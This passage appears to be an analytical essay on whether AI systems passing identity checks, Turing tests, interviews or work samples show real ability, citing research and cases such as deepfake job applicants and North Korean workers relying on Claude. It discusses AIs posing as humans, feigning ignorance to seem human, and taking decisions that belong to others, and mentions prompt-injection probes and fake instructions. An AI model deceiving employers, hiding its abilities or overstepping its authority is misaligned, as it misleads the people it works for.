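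Among migrants, permission to work could be weak evidence of skill. Britain has a visa route for skilled workers, so the brilliant mathematician might find an employer to sponsor an application. But only humans can get the visa, so an AI would not qualify however good it was at mathematics. A legislature could create a legal status for AI workers, but it could give that status to a chess program as easily as to a system that could learn any job, and receiving it would not make either more intelligent.

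For an AI that behaves honestly, the likelihood ratio is simple. Whether it has general intelligence or only narrow competence, its chance of failing the identity checks is 100%:

likelihood ratio for failure = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

An observer who thought there was a 20% chance the AI had general intelligence should still think it's 20% after the AI fails. Running the test again wouldn't help, because every honest AI would get the same result.

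Allowing dishonesty makes the result harder to interpret, because it then depends partly on whether the AI is willing to cheat. In an invented example, 70% of generally intelligent AIs refuse to use a false identity, and the other 30% try it and succeed 40% of the time. Only 20% of narrowly competent AIs refuse, perhaps because their makers took less care, and the other 80% succeed 20% of the time. Overall, 12% of the generally intelligent AIs pass, compared with 16% of the narrow ones, because fewer of them attempt the fraud. The likelihood ratio is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75, so a pass should slightly reduce the observer's confidence that the AI has general intelligence, from 20% to about 16%. In reality, the narrow AIs might refuse more often, and an observer who didn't know the refusal rates couldn't tell whether a pass should raise or lower that confidence.

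### Filling in forms as office work

The case against identity checks can be overstated, because dealing with forms is real work that people can do badly. The USCIS instructions for Form I-9 are eight pages long. An employee with only one name has to enter it as the last name and write "Unknown" for the first. Refugees must not tick the box for permanent residents, even though their permission to work may have no end date. Someone who starts on a Monday has until Thursday to produce documents. An employee who makes a mistake must correct it, then initial and date the correction.

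Checking other people's papers takes some judgement too. The Disclosure and Barring Service's *ID checking guidelines for standard/enhanced DBS check applications from 1 July 2021* give the example of a candidate whose CV shows a recent job in Liverpool but whose application lists only London addresses, which the checker may want to ask about. A British employer may also need to work out why a passport and a birth certificate show different surnames, and ask for a marriage certificate. This is close to what the bookkeeper does when an invoice and a bank statement don't match. A system that handled such cases well, including kinds it hadn't seen before, would show some of the ability the test is meant to detect.

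But this skill is separate from the status that the forms record. On Form I-9, an employee can have any number of helpers fill in or translate the employee's part, as long as each one signs a certificate. Someone who can't read English can therefore complete the form lawfully with a friend's help. An AI that has memorized all eight pages of instructions still can't complete it for itself, because it lacks the required status.

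An examiner who wanted to measure skill at handling paperwork and communication could give the AI a sample of the work that personnel departments pay people to do. The AI might get the files of 50 fictional new employees, some with expired documents or mismatched dates of birth. It would have to decide which files were in order and what to ask about the rest, write to the employees, and meet the deadlines. An AI working under its own name could do well or badly at this, so the result would be some evidence of its ability.

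How an AI reacts to the real checks could also be informative, even though the outcome isn't. One system might resubmit the same rejected form twenty times. Another might work out that it can't be an employee, tell its owner, and suggest that the owner's company offer the bookkeeping as a service. Neither would get the job, but the second would have understood the rules and found a lawful way to do the work.

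## Does being mistaken for a human show intelligence or only successful deception?

A machine that people mistake for a human has some real conversational ability. But its success also depends on how carefully those people checked, what instructions it had and whether it would lie. The imitation game already had all of these complications.

### Why Turing chose imitation

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could answer. He started from a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In most later versions, the interrogator only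 has to tell a person from a machine.

Typing hides looks and voices, which Turing thought had nothing to do with thinking. It also lets the interrogator ask about almost anything, and his sample questions cover poetry, addition and chess. He compared the game to an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator suggests that a sonnet could compare someone to a winter's day, and the witness objects that nobody would want to be compared to one. When the interrogator says that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that anyone would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep answering like this.

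Turing also argued that people judge whether a colleague thinks by what the colleague says and does, since they can't become that colleague to find out. He saw no good reason to demand more of a machine.

Turing admitted that a machine might fail the game because it thinks very differently from a person, and he called this objection "a very strong one". A man pretending to be a machine would also fail, because his slow arithmetic would give him away. But Turing thought the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did well. On his view, success is good evidence of thinking, even though a machine that fails may also think.

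### Language models in the imitation game

Some language models now do well in Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen reported five-minute games in which interrogators chatted with a human and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was human. These games involved 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) added 15-minute games with another 205 online participants.

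In the short games, Jones and Bergen gave some models a minimal prompt. They told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied recent news and details of the game. For other models, they added a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| System | Minutes | Persona? | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
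|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 | Yes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | 5 | No | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 5 | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 5 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | No | 21% |
| ELIZA | 5 | No | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 15 | Yes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 15 | Yes | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 | No | 17% |

An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona more often than that, so it seemed human more often than the actual humans did.

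ELIZA's score is hard to explain if the game measures intelligence. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that looks for key words and returns stock phrases, so it answers a sentence containing "father" with a question about your father. It did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write programs and translate between languages. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

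The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without adding to its knowledge of mathematics or bookkeeping. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result. They argue that every AI system needs some kind of instruction, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They also point out that a model can't succeed through stylistic tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person in the other window.

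That seems right as far as conversational ability goes. GPT-4.5 must have been able to talk like a person, or no prompt would have got it to 73%. But the researchers had worked out what kind of person it should be, by trying five prompts on seven models and keeping the combinations that worked best. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be worse at figuring out what that takes. An AI in the bookkeeping job would need to figure out, for instance, that a message to four colleagues about lunch should be informal. If its owner writes the character for it, the owner deserves some of the credit when it passes.

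In *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, Dolgikh (2024) questions the common assumption that a long enough conversation would expose a mere imitator, because language models can reproduce human text so precisely. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games give him some support. LLaMa is the best comparison because they used it in both the five-minute and 15-minute games. Online participants chose it as the human 65% of the time after five minutes and 56% after fifteen, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

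Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result. They set no time limit, and interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. They also ran Turing's original game as a benchmark. Interrogators told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37 games, so the men were much better impostors than the machine.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed. Their data barely support this, because longer games did not lead to significantly more correct answers. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and its prompt told it to write formally, in no more than two sentences. A current model with a better prompt might do much better.

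### Hiding what a machine does well

Turing expected that a machine would sometimes make arithmetic mistakes on purpose so as not to seem too accurate to be human. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford thought that passing for human was a silly goal for a machine. A contestant must keep track of the impression it is making and conceal any inhuman talent, so researchers who aimed to pass the test would end up building "an artificial con artist". Hayes and Ford compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Humans can also lose by being too good. In the Loebner competition, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

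Jones and Bergen's results support them. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. A model could therefore improve its chances of passing by pretending to be ignorant.

Employment removes some of this pressure, since a bookkeeper doesn't have to persuade anyone that a rival is a machine, and the firm wants the sums to be right. But an AI that can reconcile a month of invoices in two minutes would have to hold back the results to seem human, and the firm would get its accounts late. This would happen every month, so a longer test doesn't weaken the objection.

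Hayes and Ford also complain that the imitation game is an experiment designed to detect nothing. If the judge finds no difference between the person and the machine, there may be none, or the judge may not have asked the right questions. Six months in a job helps with this only if somebody is looking for a difference. Hayes and Ford point out that if a machine played the man's part in Turing's original game, the interrogator would be looking for a man and wouldn't consider that a player might be a machine. The bookkeeper's colleagues are in much the same position. The most accurate interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, which people hardly ever do to a new colleague. Fifteen minutes with a suspicious stranger could therefore be a harder test of passing than several months with a friendly team.

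Work is harder to fake than conversation, even to gullible people. ELIZA fooled some interrogators for 15 minutes, but it couldn't have reconciled an invoice. A manager who likes the new bookkeeper will still hear from a supplier who hasn't been paid.

Another of their objections is that the imitation game measures only complete success, so a player who is convincing in 90% of remarks will nearly always lose. This problem grows with the length of the test. Suppose the AI sends 2,500 messages in six months, and each has a one in a thousand chance of giving it away. Its chance of going undetected is 0.999 to the power of 2,500, or about 8%. Real colleagues would probably overlook an odd message or two. If they didn't, the AI would very likely fail because of its rare slips, however good its other messages and the ledgers were.

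### Testing for a human life

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines an island where seagulls are the only things that fly. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flying, so they decide that a machine can fly if nobody watching on radar can ever tell it from a seagull. This test correctly rejects stones and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets and bats. In French's view, the Turing test likewise detects human intelligence but will miss other kinds.

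French thought a clever interrogator could always expose a machine that hadn't lived a human life by asking "subcognitive" questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people pick up from experience. For example, the interrogator might ask how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10, or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear. Most people find the first awful and the second rather sweet, although neither word exists. The interrogator would ask ordinary people 50 to 100 such questions before the test, then see which contestant's answers were closer to the average.

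French agreed with Turing that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. But he thought only something with human experiences, such as falling off a bicycle or tasting strawberries, could pass, so failing would not prove a lack of intelligence.

The language models that beat real people in Jones and Bergen's games had never tasted a strawberry, yet asking about human experiences was one of the interrogators' least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models' training text is full of people describing experiences such as being in love. However, the interrogators didn't poll anyone beforehand or compare ratings, so French's more demanding test might still identify these models.

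Whether French's objection applies depends on the job. A remote bookkeeper can chase a late payment without knowing what a hangover feels like. But the objection gets stronger the longer an AI holds that job, because colleagues will still ask about the weekend. Over six months, the AI would have to invent a school, a commute and perhaps an old injury, and remember them all.

For a copywriter, however, human associations are part of the skill, so testing for them is relevant to the job. French's examples of subcognitive questions include rating advertising slogans, which copywriters do for a living. When the supplement company turned down Octavius Fabrius because the writing was too obviously AI, it may have detected a lack of the associations that good copy needs.

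### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block worried that unintelligent machines would pass, whereas French worried that intelligent ones would fail. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. That processing doesn't have to be like a human's. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved just as we do but had very different psychological mechanisms. His example of an unintelligent machine that would pass is one that does no thinking at all.

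Suppose programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. After the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. All its answers make sense because the programmers thought of them in advance, but the machine only looks them up.

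The table would have to be very large. If each sentence is a choice from about a million sensible ones, that is 20 bits of choice, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Then:

number of possible conversations = 2^(20 × number of sentences)

A chat of 50 sentences could go 2^1,000 ways. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms, so a table that stored one conversation on each atom would run out of atoms at the fourteenth sentence. Six months of office messages might come to 5,000 sentences, which could go 2^100,000 ways, a number about 30,000 digits long.

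The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing a colleague might say. Then only the colleagues' choices multiply, which reduces the number of possible histories to 2^500 for the chat and 2^50,000 for the six months, still far too many to store. The estimate of a million sentences doesn't matter much either, because even if colleagues chose between only two sentences each time, 2,500 choices would produce 2^2,500 possible histories.

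The table gets so big because it has to account for everything said so far. A machine that looked only at the latest sentence would need about a million entries, which would fit on a phone, but it couldn't remember in June a promise it made in March.

So no physical lookup table could keep the bookkeeping job. Anything that keeps it must work out its replies by a much shorter method that uses patterns in what people say and do. Such a method doesn't need a huge machine. According to Turing, the computer at Manchester in 1950 could store about 165,000 bits, roughly 20 kilobytes, so it had 2^165,000 possible states. That is far more than the number of ways the office messages could go, and nobody had to list the states.

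The shorter method could be general intelligence, but it could also be narrow competence at accounts and office chat. In the likelihood ratio, lookup tables add nothing to the chance that an AI without general intelligence would last six months, but narrow systems might still add to it.

The arithmetic also does not refute Block's philosophical point. He wanted to show that intelligent behaviour does not logically entail intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that, even if nobody could ever build it. Even forty years in a job would not logically prove that an AI was intelligent. Some philosophers dispute the example itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes as Block claims.

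In practice, an employer can mostly ignore the gap between seeming to think and thinking, because it exists for human employees too. A colleague's emails don't logically prove that the colleague thinks.

### The penalty for honesty

A human witness in the imitation game can win by telling the truth, but a machine has to lie. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models". An AI that won't deny being an AI will fail as soon as somebody asks if it is one, however well it can talk or work.

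Before running the test, researchers have to deal with chatbots that admit to being machines. Jones and Bergen note that a language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting what it is. Temtsin and colleagues asked each candidate chatbot "Are you a bot?" and disqualified any that said yes. They also instructed the winner to deny being a robot if anyone asked. Their experiment therefore measured how well a machine could imitate a human only after they had excluded the chatbots that answered truthfully.

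Jones and Bergen's data allow a rough estimate of how much honesty would lower a model's success rate. Interrogators asked directly whether a witness was human in 19% of games. If a model were exactly as convincing as GPT-4.5 with its persona, but told the truth and lost whenever this happened, its success rate would fall from 73% to about 59%, even though it was no less able. This assumes those games are otherwise typical.

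The longer a job lasts, the more likely an honest AI is to fail, because it will admit to being an AI if somebody sincerely asks. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that somebody asks an AI bookkeeper this question. The chance that nobody asks for 26 weeks is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. An honest AI would then fail about three times in four, even if its conversation and ledgers were perfect.

An AI with stricter standards of honesty would either turn down the job or say on the application that it was an AI. Applying under a human name, with an invented career, misleads the employer even if nobody asks whether the applicant is human.

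Misleading people for months takes some intelligence, because the AI has to keep track of what each colleague believes and notice when one becomes suspicious. Hayes and Ford, who disliked the exercise, accepted that it would require more than ordinary conversational ability. But, as with false identities, the result also depends on whether the AI is willing to deceive people.

Block distinguishes the capacity to act intelligently from the disposition to do so. A machine may have the capacity but not the disposition, for example because it believes that acting intelligently is not in its interest. Passing requires both the capacity to seem human and the disposition to use it, so an examiner should record why an AI failed. If it convinced everyone for four months and then truthfully said it was an AI when asked, those months are still evidence of what it can do. Being caught in the first week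 because it forgot a conversation with a colleague from the day before is evidence of a real weakness.

The honesty problem is also worse in a job than in the imitation game. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of the witnesses was a machine and had agreed to guess which. A model that pretends to be human in that setting is a bit like an actor, and a developer who cared about honesty might allow it. The bookkeeping firm hasn't agreed to any such test, so the same model might reasonably play the game and refuse the job.

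An experimenter could ask for the firm's agreement by telling staff beforehand that some of their remote colleagues might be AIs, although such a general notice probably wouldn't be enough in the EU. But the staff would then try to identify the AIs, and some would test new colleagues by sending them nonsense messages.

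## Does passing an interview show that a candidate can do the work?

Doing well in an interview is moderate evidence that a human can do the job. It is much weaker evidence that an AI can, because psychologists have measured the link between interview performance and job performance only in people.

### How well hiring methods predict performance

Personnel psychologists judge a hiring method by its predictive validity, which is the correlation between people's scores on the method and how well they do the job, usually as rated by their supervisors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores predicted performance perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were no help in predicting it.

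Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised 85 years of this research in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, and their figures were the standard for a long time. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recalculated those figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and got lower numbers.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Share of the variation in performance (revised) |
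|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | No revised figure | – |
| Reference check | 0.26 | No revised figure | – |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, usually drawn from an analysis of the job, and the interviewer scores each answer. An unstructured interview is a conversation from which the interviewer forms an overall impression. In a job tryout, the employer hires people with little screening and watches them work for six to eight months, about as long as the bookkeeping job.

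The last column is the square of the revised correlation. For a structured interview, 0.42² is about 0.18, so differences in interview scores account for about 18% of the variation in how well people do the job. The rest comes from things the interview missed. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, and an employer picks two candidates at random, the one who interviewed better will be the better worker about 64% of the time. With an unstructured interview, the figure is about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

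The 0.42 figure is an average, and some interviews predict performance far better than others. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues therefore suggest reading it as 0.42 "plus or minus .24".

### Why the estimates fell

Much of the fall comes from a statistical correction that earlier researchers had overused. If a firm hires only the top tenth of the people it interviews, its employees' interview scores hardly differ, and the correlation between those scores and job performance comes out too low. Researchers call this range restriction and correct for it by raising the estimated correlation.

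Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 interview estimates came from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), which collected 245 correlations covering 86,311 people. In the studies that Schmidt and Hunter used, the raw correlation for structured interviews was 0.28. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

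Sackett and colleagues object to the last step. The size of the correction came from studies of job applicants, but about 80% of studies test people who already have the job. Those people were hired on some other basis, so their scores on the new test vary nearly as much as applicants' would. Without the correction, the estimate returns to 0.37, and averaging it with a newer set of studies gives 0.42.

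The estimate for work samples fell for a different reason. The 1998 figure relied on old evidence, and a later review of 54 studies found a lower correlation. The estimate for cognitive tests has fallen twice. A review of 113 studies from this century now puts it at 0.23, perhaps because fewer people work in factories and more work in teams, where getting on with colleagues counts towards performance.

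There was too little information to calculate a new figure for reference checks. Schmidt and Hunter already suspected that the old figure of 0.26 was out of date, because many American employers, afraid of lawsuits, would confirm only a former employee's job title and dates of employment. OPM's *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, recommends references mainly for choosing among a few finalists.

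Oh, Le and Roth dispute the lower numbers, arguing that range restriction can matter among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues reply that this happens only under unusual conditions, such as when a firm hired fewer than one applicant in ten using a very similar test. Even with the most range restriction they consider plausible, the correlation between structured interview scores and job performance would rise only to 0.45. On either side's figures, an interview leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained.

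### Why the figures do not carry over to an AI

An interviewer who hears a candidate explain clearly how to handle a disputed invoice infers that the candidate knows accounts, is careful and will stay careful in the job. Schmidt and Hunter think that interviews probably measure a mixture of experience, mental ability and personality traits such as conscientiousness. The inference is reasonable for people because these qualities often occur together. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that someone who is good at one sort of mental task is, on average, better than most people at other sorts.

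AI systems can have much stranger combinations of abilities. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a champion Go program that could not play at all on a board with 20 lines a side instead of 19, a change that a human beginner might not notice. Davis also points out that people nearly always find it easier to understand something than to produce it, while the reverse is often true of computers. A fluent answer about invoices is therefore better evidence of understanding when it comes from a person than when it comes from an AI system.

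Davis was writing when GPT-3 was new, and current models could easily answer many of the questions that he says programs couldn't answer then, such as whether it is possible to fold a watermelon. His reasons for caution don't depend on those examples. People who write tests for humans take common sense for granted, so they hardly ever check for it, and they rarely reward anyone for saying "I don't know", which is often the right answer at work. He concludes that employers shouldn't judge an AI by "the same yardsticks applied to human job applicants".

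Interviewers often ask candidates to describe a time when they missed a deadline, because what people did in earlier jobs is a good guide to what they will do in the next one. This kind of question fails when an AI is passing as human, because its career is invented and it has to invent the missed deadline too. Its answer shows that it can write a plausible story about a conscientious employee, but not how it would behave in the job.

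The interviewer also can't assume that there is a stable trait behind the story. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that researchers can reasonably assume people have a trait like conscientiousness, but can't assume this of a language model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) offers some experimental support. It found that models' scores on human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality were a poor guide to what the models did in later tasks. Those questionnaires aren't job interviews, but an interviewer who asks candidates how careful they are runs the same risk.

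AI models that are better at one task tend, to some extent, to be better at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared models' scores on eight benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.82, although some pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common. Earlier studies described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. So a model that explains accounting better than its rivals is quite possibly better at doing accounts too. But the last of these papers warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and none of the benchmarks in these studies tests anything like keeping ledgers for six months.

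Even a perfect correlation among AIs would not let an employer use human standards. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain this with the idea of measurement invariance. A test has it if a person and an AI with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting any given score. Their simplest model of a test score is:

score = starting level + (weight × ability) + noise

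Suppose, as an invented example, that bookkeeping ability runs from 0 to 100 and that an interview score equals ability plus a starting level, which is 0 for humans and 30 for AIs because AIs are so fluent. A human who scores 80 has an ability of 80, but an AI with the same score has an ability of only 50. AIs with higher scores are still better bookkeepers than AIs with lower scores, but an employer who reads their scores as human scores will overrate each of them by 30 points.

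The figures could be recalculated for AIs by interviewing a few hundred AI systems, putting them all to work and comparing their interview scores with their job performance. But if nearly every current model gives polished answers, their scores will hardly differ and can't predict much, which would be a real case of range restriction.

### Work samples and the AI floor

Davis advises testing how well an AI does a well-defined task in a particular workplace, including how it handles misspelt data and unusual cases. Some recent evidence about this comes from research on human candidates. Candidates may copy an AI's answers, so the designers of a test that allows AI need to know how well the AI would do alone.

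*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls this the AI floor. It is the success rate of the best "cheap strategy", meaning a way of answering that takes little effort and none of the skill being tested. The usual one is to paste the task into the AI and send back whatever it writes. If the floor is c, and F is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of the task, then:

chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × F

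If candidates who can't manage the human part still pass 50% of the time, a candidate who has a 40% chance of managing it passes 70% of the time. A high floor like this makes it hard to tell good candidates from bad ones. A test with a 50% floor needs three times as many questions to be as precise as a test with no floor.

For anyone who wants to know about the AI instead of the candidate, the floor is the useful result, because it is roughly the AI's own score on a sample of office work. The researchers estimated it in October 2026 with about 700 simulated runs of one commercial model. In some runs they pasted in the whole task, in others they pasted it in pieces, and in 60 they passed on each new message as it arrived. Many familiar ways of making a task hard made no difference to the model:

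- It kept to a rule written in the materials in 10 runs out of 10.
- It got a calculation with several steps right in 5 out of 5.
- It noticed that two figures conflicted in 10 out of 10.
- It corrected every error in a draft, when it also had the source, in all 15 runs across two tasks.
- It took the careful course whenever the materials contained pressure or disagreement.

The researchers also left an agent running overnight to handle a stream of simulated messages, and much of this work is what a bookkeeper does every day. Some messages demanded refunds or contained fake instructions to cancel orders. The agent paid no refunds and obeyed none of the fake instructions, even when its own instructions were a single line.

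According to the paper, the person still has to act, notice what arrives later, know whose decision something is, finish work for whoever will receive it, and understand what they sent. Some of these are limits of copying and pasting more than of AI. A candidate who pastes in the task at nine o'clock can't include a message that comes at ten, but an agent connected to the inbox would see it. The examiners tested understanding by switching the AI off and questioning the candidate, but they could have questioned the AI instead.

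Recognizing who should make a decision looks more like a real weakness. In one task, the model mostly passed a decision back to the person responsible for it. When the researchers removed two sentences hinting that the decision was that person's, the model recommended a course of action itself in 7 or 8 runs out of 10. A bookkeeper with the same habit might write off a debt that only the manager may write off. The model's mistakes could also depend on details that a person would think irrelevant. In 9 out of 10 runs of another task, it left in a fault that a careful person would have removed. After the researchers added six background facts, it did so in only 4. Davis had warned about this kind of sensitivity in much weaker systems.

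The results need some caution because they come from one model and an AI assistant marked the answers. The researchers kept rewriting questions until the model failed them, so its failures on the final versions are weak evidence of how it would do ordinary office work. Its successes are more informative, since the researchers were trying to make it fail. The researchers work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. The institute would benefit if people believed that ordinary tests no longer work and that a better one is possible.

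### What an interview adds

An AI that passes an interview by discussing accruals sensibly for an hour knows a fair amount about accounting and can follow a conversation, provided nobody is secretly helping it. A bad interview may be more informative than a good one, because an AI that can't explain what an accrual is probably shouldn't keep the books.

An AI that can't do the job may interview almost as well as one that can, so passing may be only weak evidence of ability. Nobody has measured the real pass rates, and the figures here are invented. Suppose 60% of people who can do the bookkeeping pass the interview, and 30% of those who can't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an employer who started at 50% confidence would be 67% confident after a pass. If 95% of capable AIs and 85% of incapable ones pass the interview, the ratio is about 1.1, and confidence rises only to 53%. If 90% of capable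 AIs and 15% of incapable ones pass a work sample, the ratio is 6 and confidence rises to 86%.

There is reason to prefer a work sample when the candidate is an AI, even though structured interviews predict human performance better. An hour's work sample mostly shows what people can do when they are trying hard. Their performance over a year also depends on their usual effort and how they treat their colleagues, and an interview may pick up some of this. An employer has much less reason to think an interview reveals these traits in an AI, but a work sample still shows the AI's work.

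The difference between the two methods also depends on what happens in the interview. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* argues that structured interviews predict well when they draw on the same knowledge and skills as the job. An interviewer who asks the candidate to find the mistake in a messy ledger is already using a work sample. For a call-centre job, an hour talking to a difficult "customer" would be one too.

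An examiner can give the same work sample to a fresh copy of an AI as often as necessary, which isn't possible with a person. According to the paper on the AI floor, five successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the AI fails less than 45% of the time, and it takes 29 in a row to show that it fails less than 10% of the time. The examiner should also vary the task, since success on one piece of work is a weak guide to success on another, and repeat the whole exercise whenever the maker changes the model.

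A trial period can catch mistakes that are too rare to appear in a work sample. Davis worries about AI errors that are rare but disastrous, such as paying a supplier a thousand times too much. If the AI makes such an error on one invoice in 1,000, a work sample of 50 invoices will miss it about 95% of the time. In a six-month trial with 3,000 invoices, the AI has about a 95% chance of making the error at least once, although somebody still has to notice it.

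Schmidt and Hunter observed that supervisors running trials of human employees dislike dismissing people who are nearly good enough, so they gradually lower the standard until almost everyone meets it. A manager who has grown fond of an AI bookkeeper could easily do the same, especially if it seems human. The firm can guard against this by deciding before the trial how many mistakes it will accept.

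## Have identity and working ability come apart in real cases?

Employers usually assume that a worker's identity and ability come from the same person, but in some real cases they have come from different sources. Companies have offered jobs to people who don't exist, and workers who apparently couldn't program have kept programming jobs with an AI's help. In 2026 an AI agent set more records than any human entrant in a contest that OpenAI used partly to find recruits, but it had to enter through its engineer's account.

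### A person behind an AI disguise

Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, wanted to see how far he could get by applying for jobs as someone else. HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real* describes two attempts. He first applied to a large IT firm as "Jack Morris", a salesman with an AI-altered version of Moore's face, an invented career and a counterfeit passport. The firm offered him a job at £38,000 a year after two rounds of interviews.

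A colleague told Moore that anyone could swap a face and that doing it as a woman would be more impressive. He spent four months creating "Jackie Morris", using software that changed both his face and his voice during live calls. He applied as Jackie for a fixed-term marketing job at £30,000. The company invited four of the 262 applicants to interview and offered Jackie the job. Moore turned down both jobs and never told either firm what he had done.

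Moore used AI to disguise himself but did most of the talking himself. His success shows that interviewers can watch and listen to a candidate at length and still be wrong about who it is. It shows much less about his ability, because he never did a day's work in either job. He also had help during Jackie's video interview, when a program listened to the questions and suggested answers if he was unsure. The interviewer said afterwards that she was impressed by how well the candidate knew the subject.

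Beating 261 other applicants was also less impressive than it sounds, because the company rejected 258 of them before the interviews, presumably by comparing their applications with one that Moore had made up. If he had applied honestly, with his actual experience in crime prevention, he might not have reached the last four.

The experiment also does not show that a false identity would survive formal checks. Moore withdrew before starting work, so it is possible that neither firm examined the passports. HCAMag says he had "the CEO's permission" for the first application but does not make clear which company's CEO gave it.

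The story comes from Moore himself, who presented it at a security trade conference and whose employer sells security products. But his advice does little to promote them, since he says he eventually fooled every detection tool he tried and recommends meeting candidates in person instead. His estimate that an impostor could keep a remote job for at least a month is a guess.

### North Korean workers who relied on AI

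For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false identities to earn money despite sanctions. These workers used to need years of training, which limited how many the regime could send. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a newer group who seemed unable to write code, fix bugs or compose a professional message without help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They still passed technical interviews and kept engineering jobs.

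The scheme is older than language models, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The workers used false identities in both periods, but their ability came first from training and later largely from a language model. If Anthropic is right, many employers did not notice the difference.

Anthropic sorted the operators' use of Claude by type of activity:

| Activity | Share of use |
|---|---|
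| Frontend development, meaning the parts of a website or app that users see | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development, meaning the parts that run on a server | 3% |

About 80% of the operators' Claude use was consistent with already having a job. We can learn more about job performance from this case than from Moore's, because the operators mostly used Claude for the work itself and had to satisfy an employer after the interview.

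These figures are shares of what the operators did with Claude, so they don't measure how much work the operators did without it. Good programmers also ask Claude to write components and fix bugs. Anthropic inferred that the operators lacked skill partly from how basic their questions were. That inference is reasonable when an engineer asks how to use Outlook, but less so when one asks Claude to revise some code. Anthropic published simulated prompts, not the operators' own words.

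Anthropic found "a large number of accounts" but does not say how many operators there were, how long they kept their jobs or how many employers dismissed them. It cites "public reporting" for its statement that the operators worked at Fortune 500 companies, but the shorter summary on its website omits this qualification.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it has some interest in people believing Claude can enable an unskilled person to do an engineering job. But few companies would want to announce that a sanctioned regime had been using their product. The general finding is credible, though the report's phrase "complete dependency" is stronger than its evidence supports.

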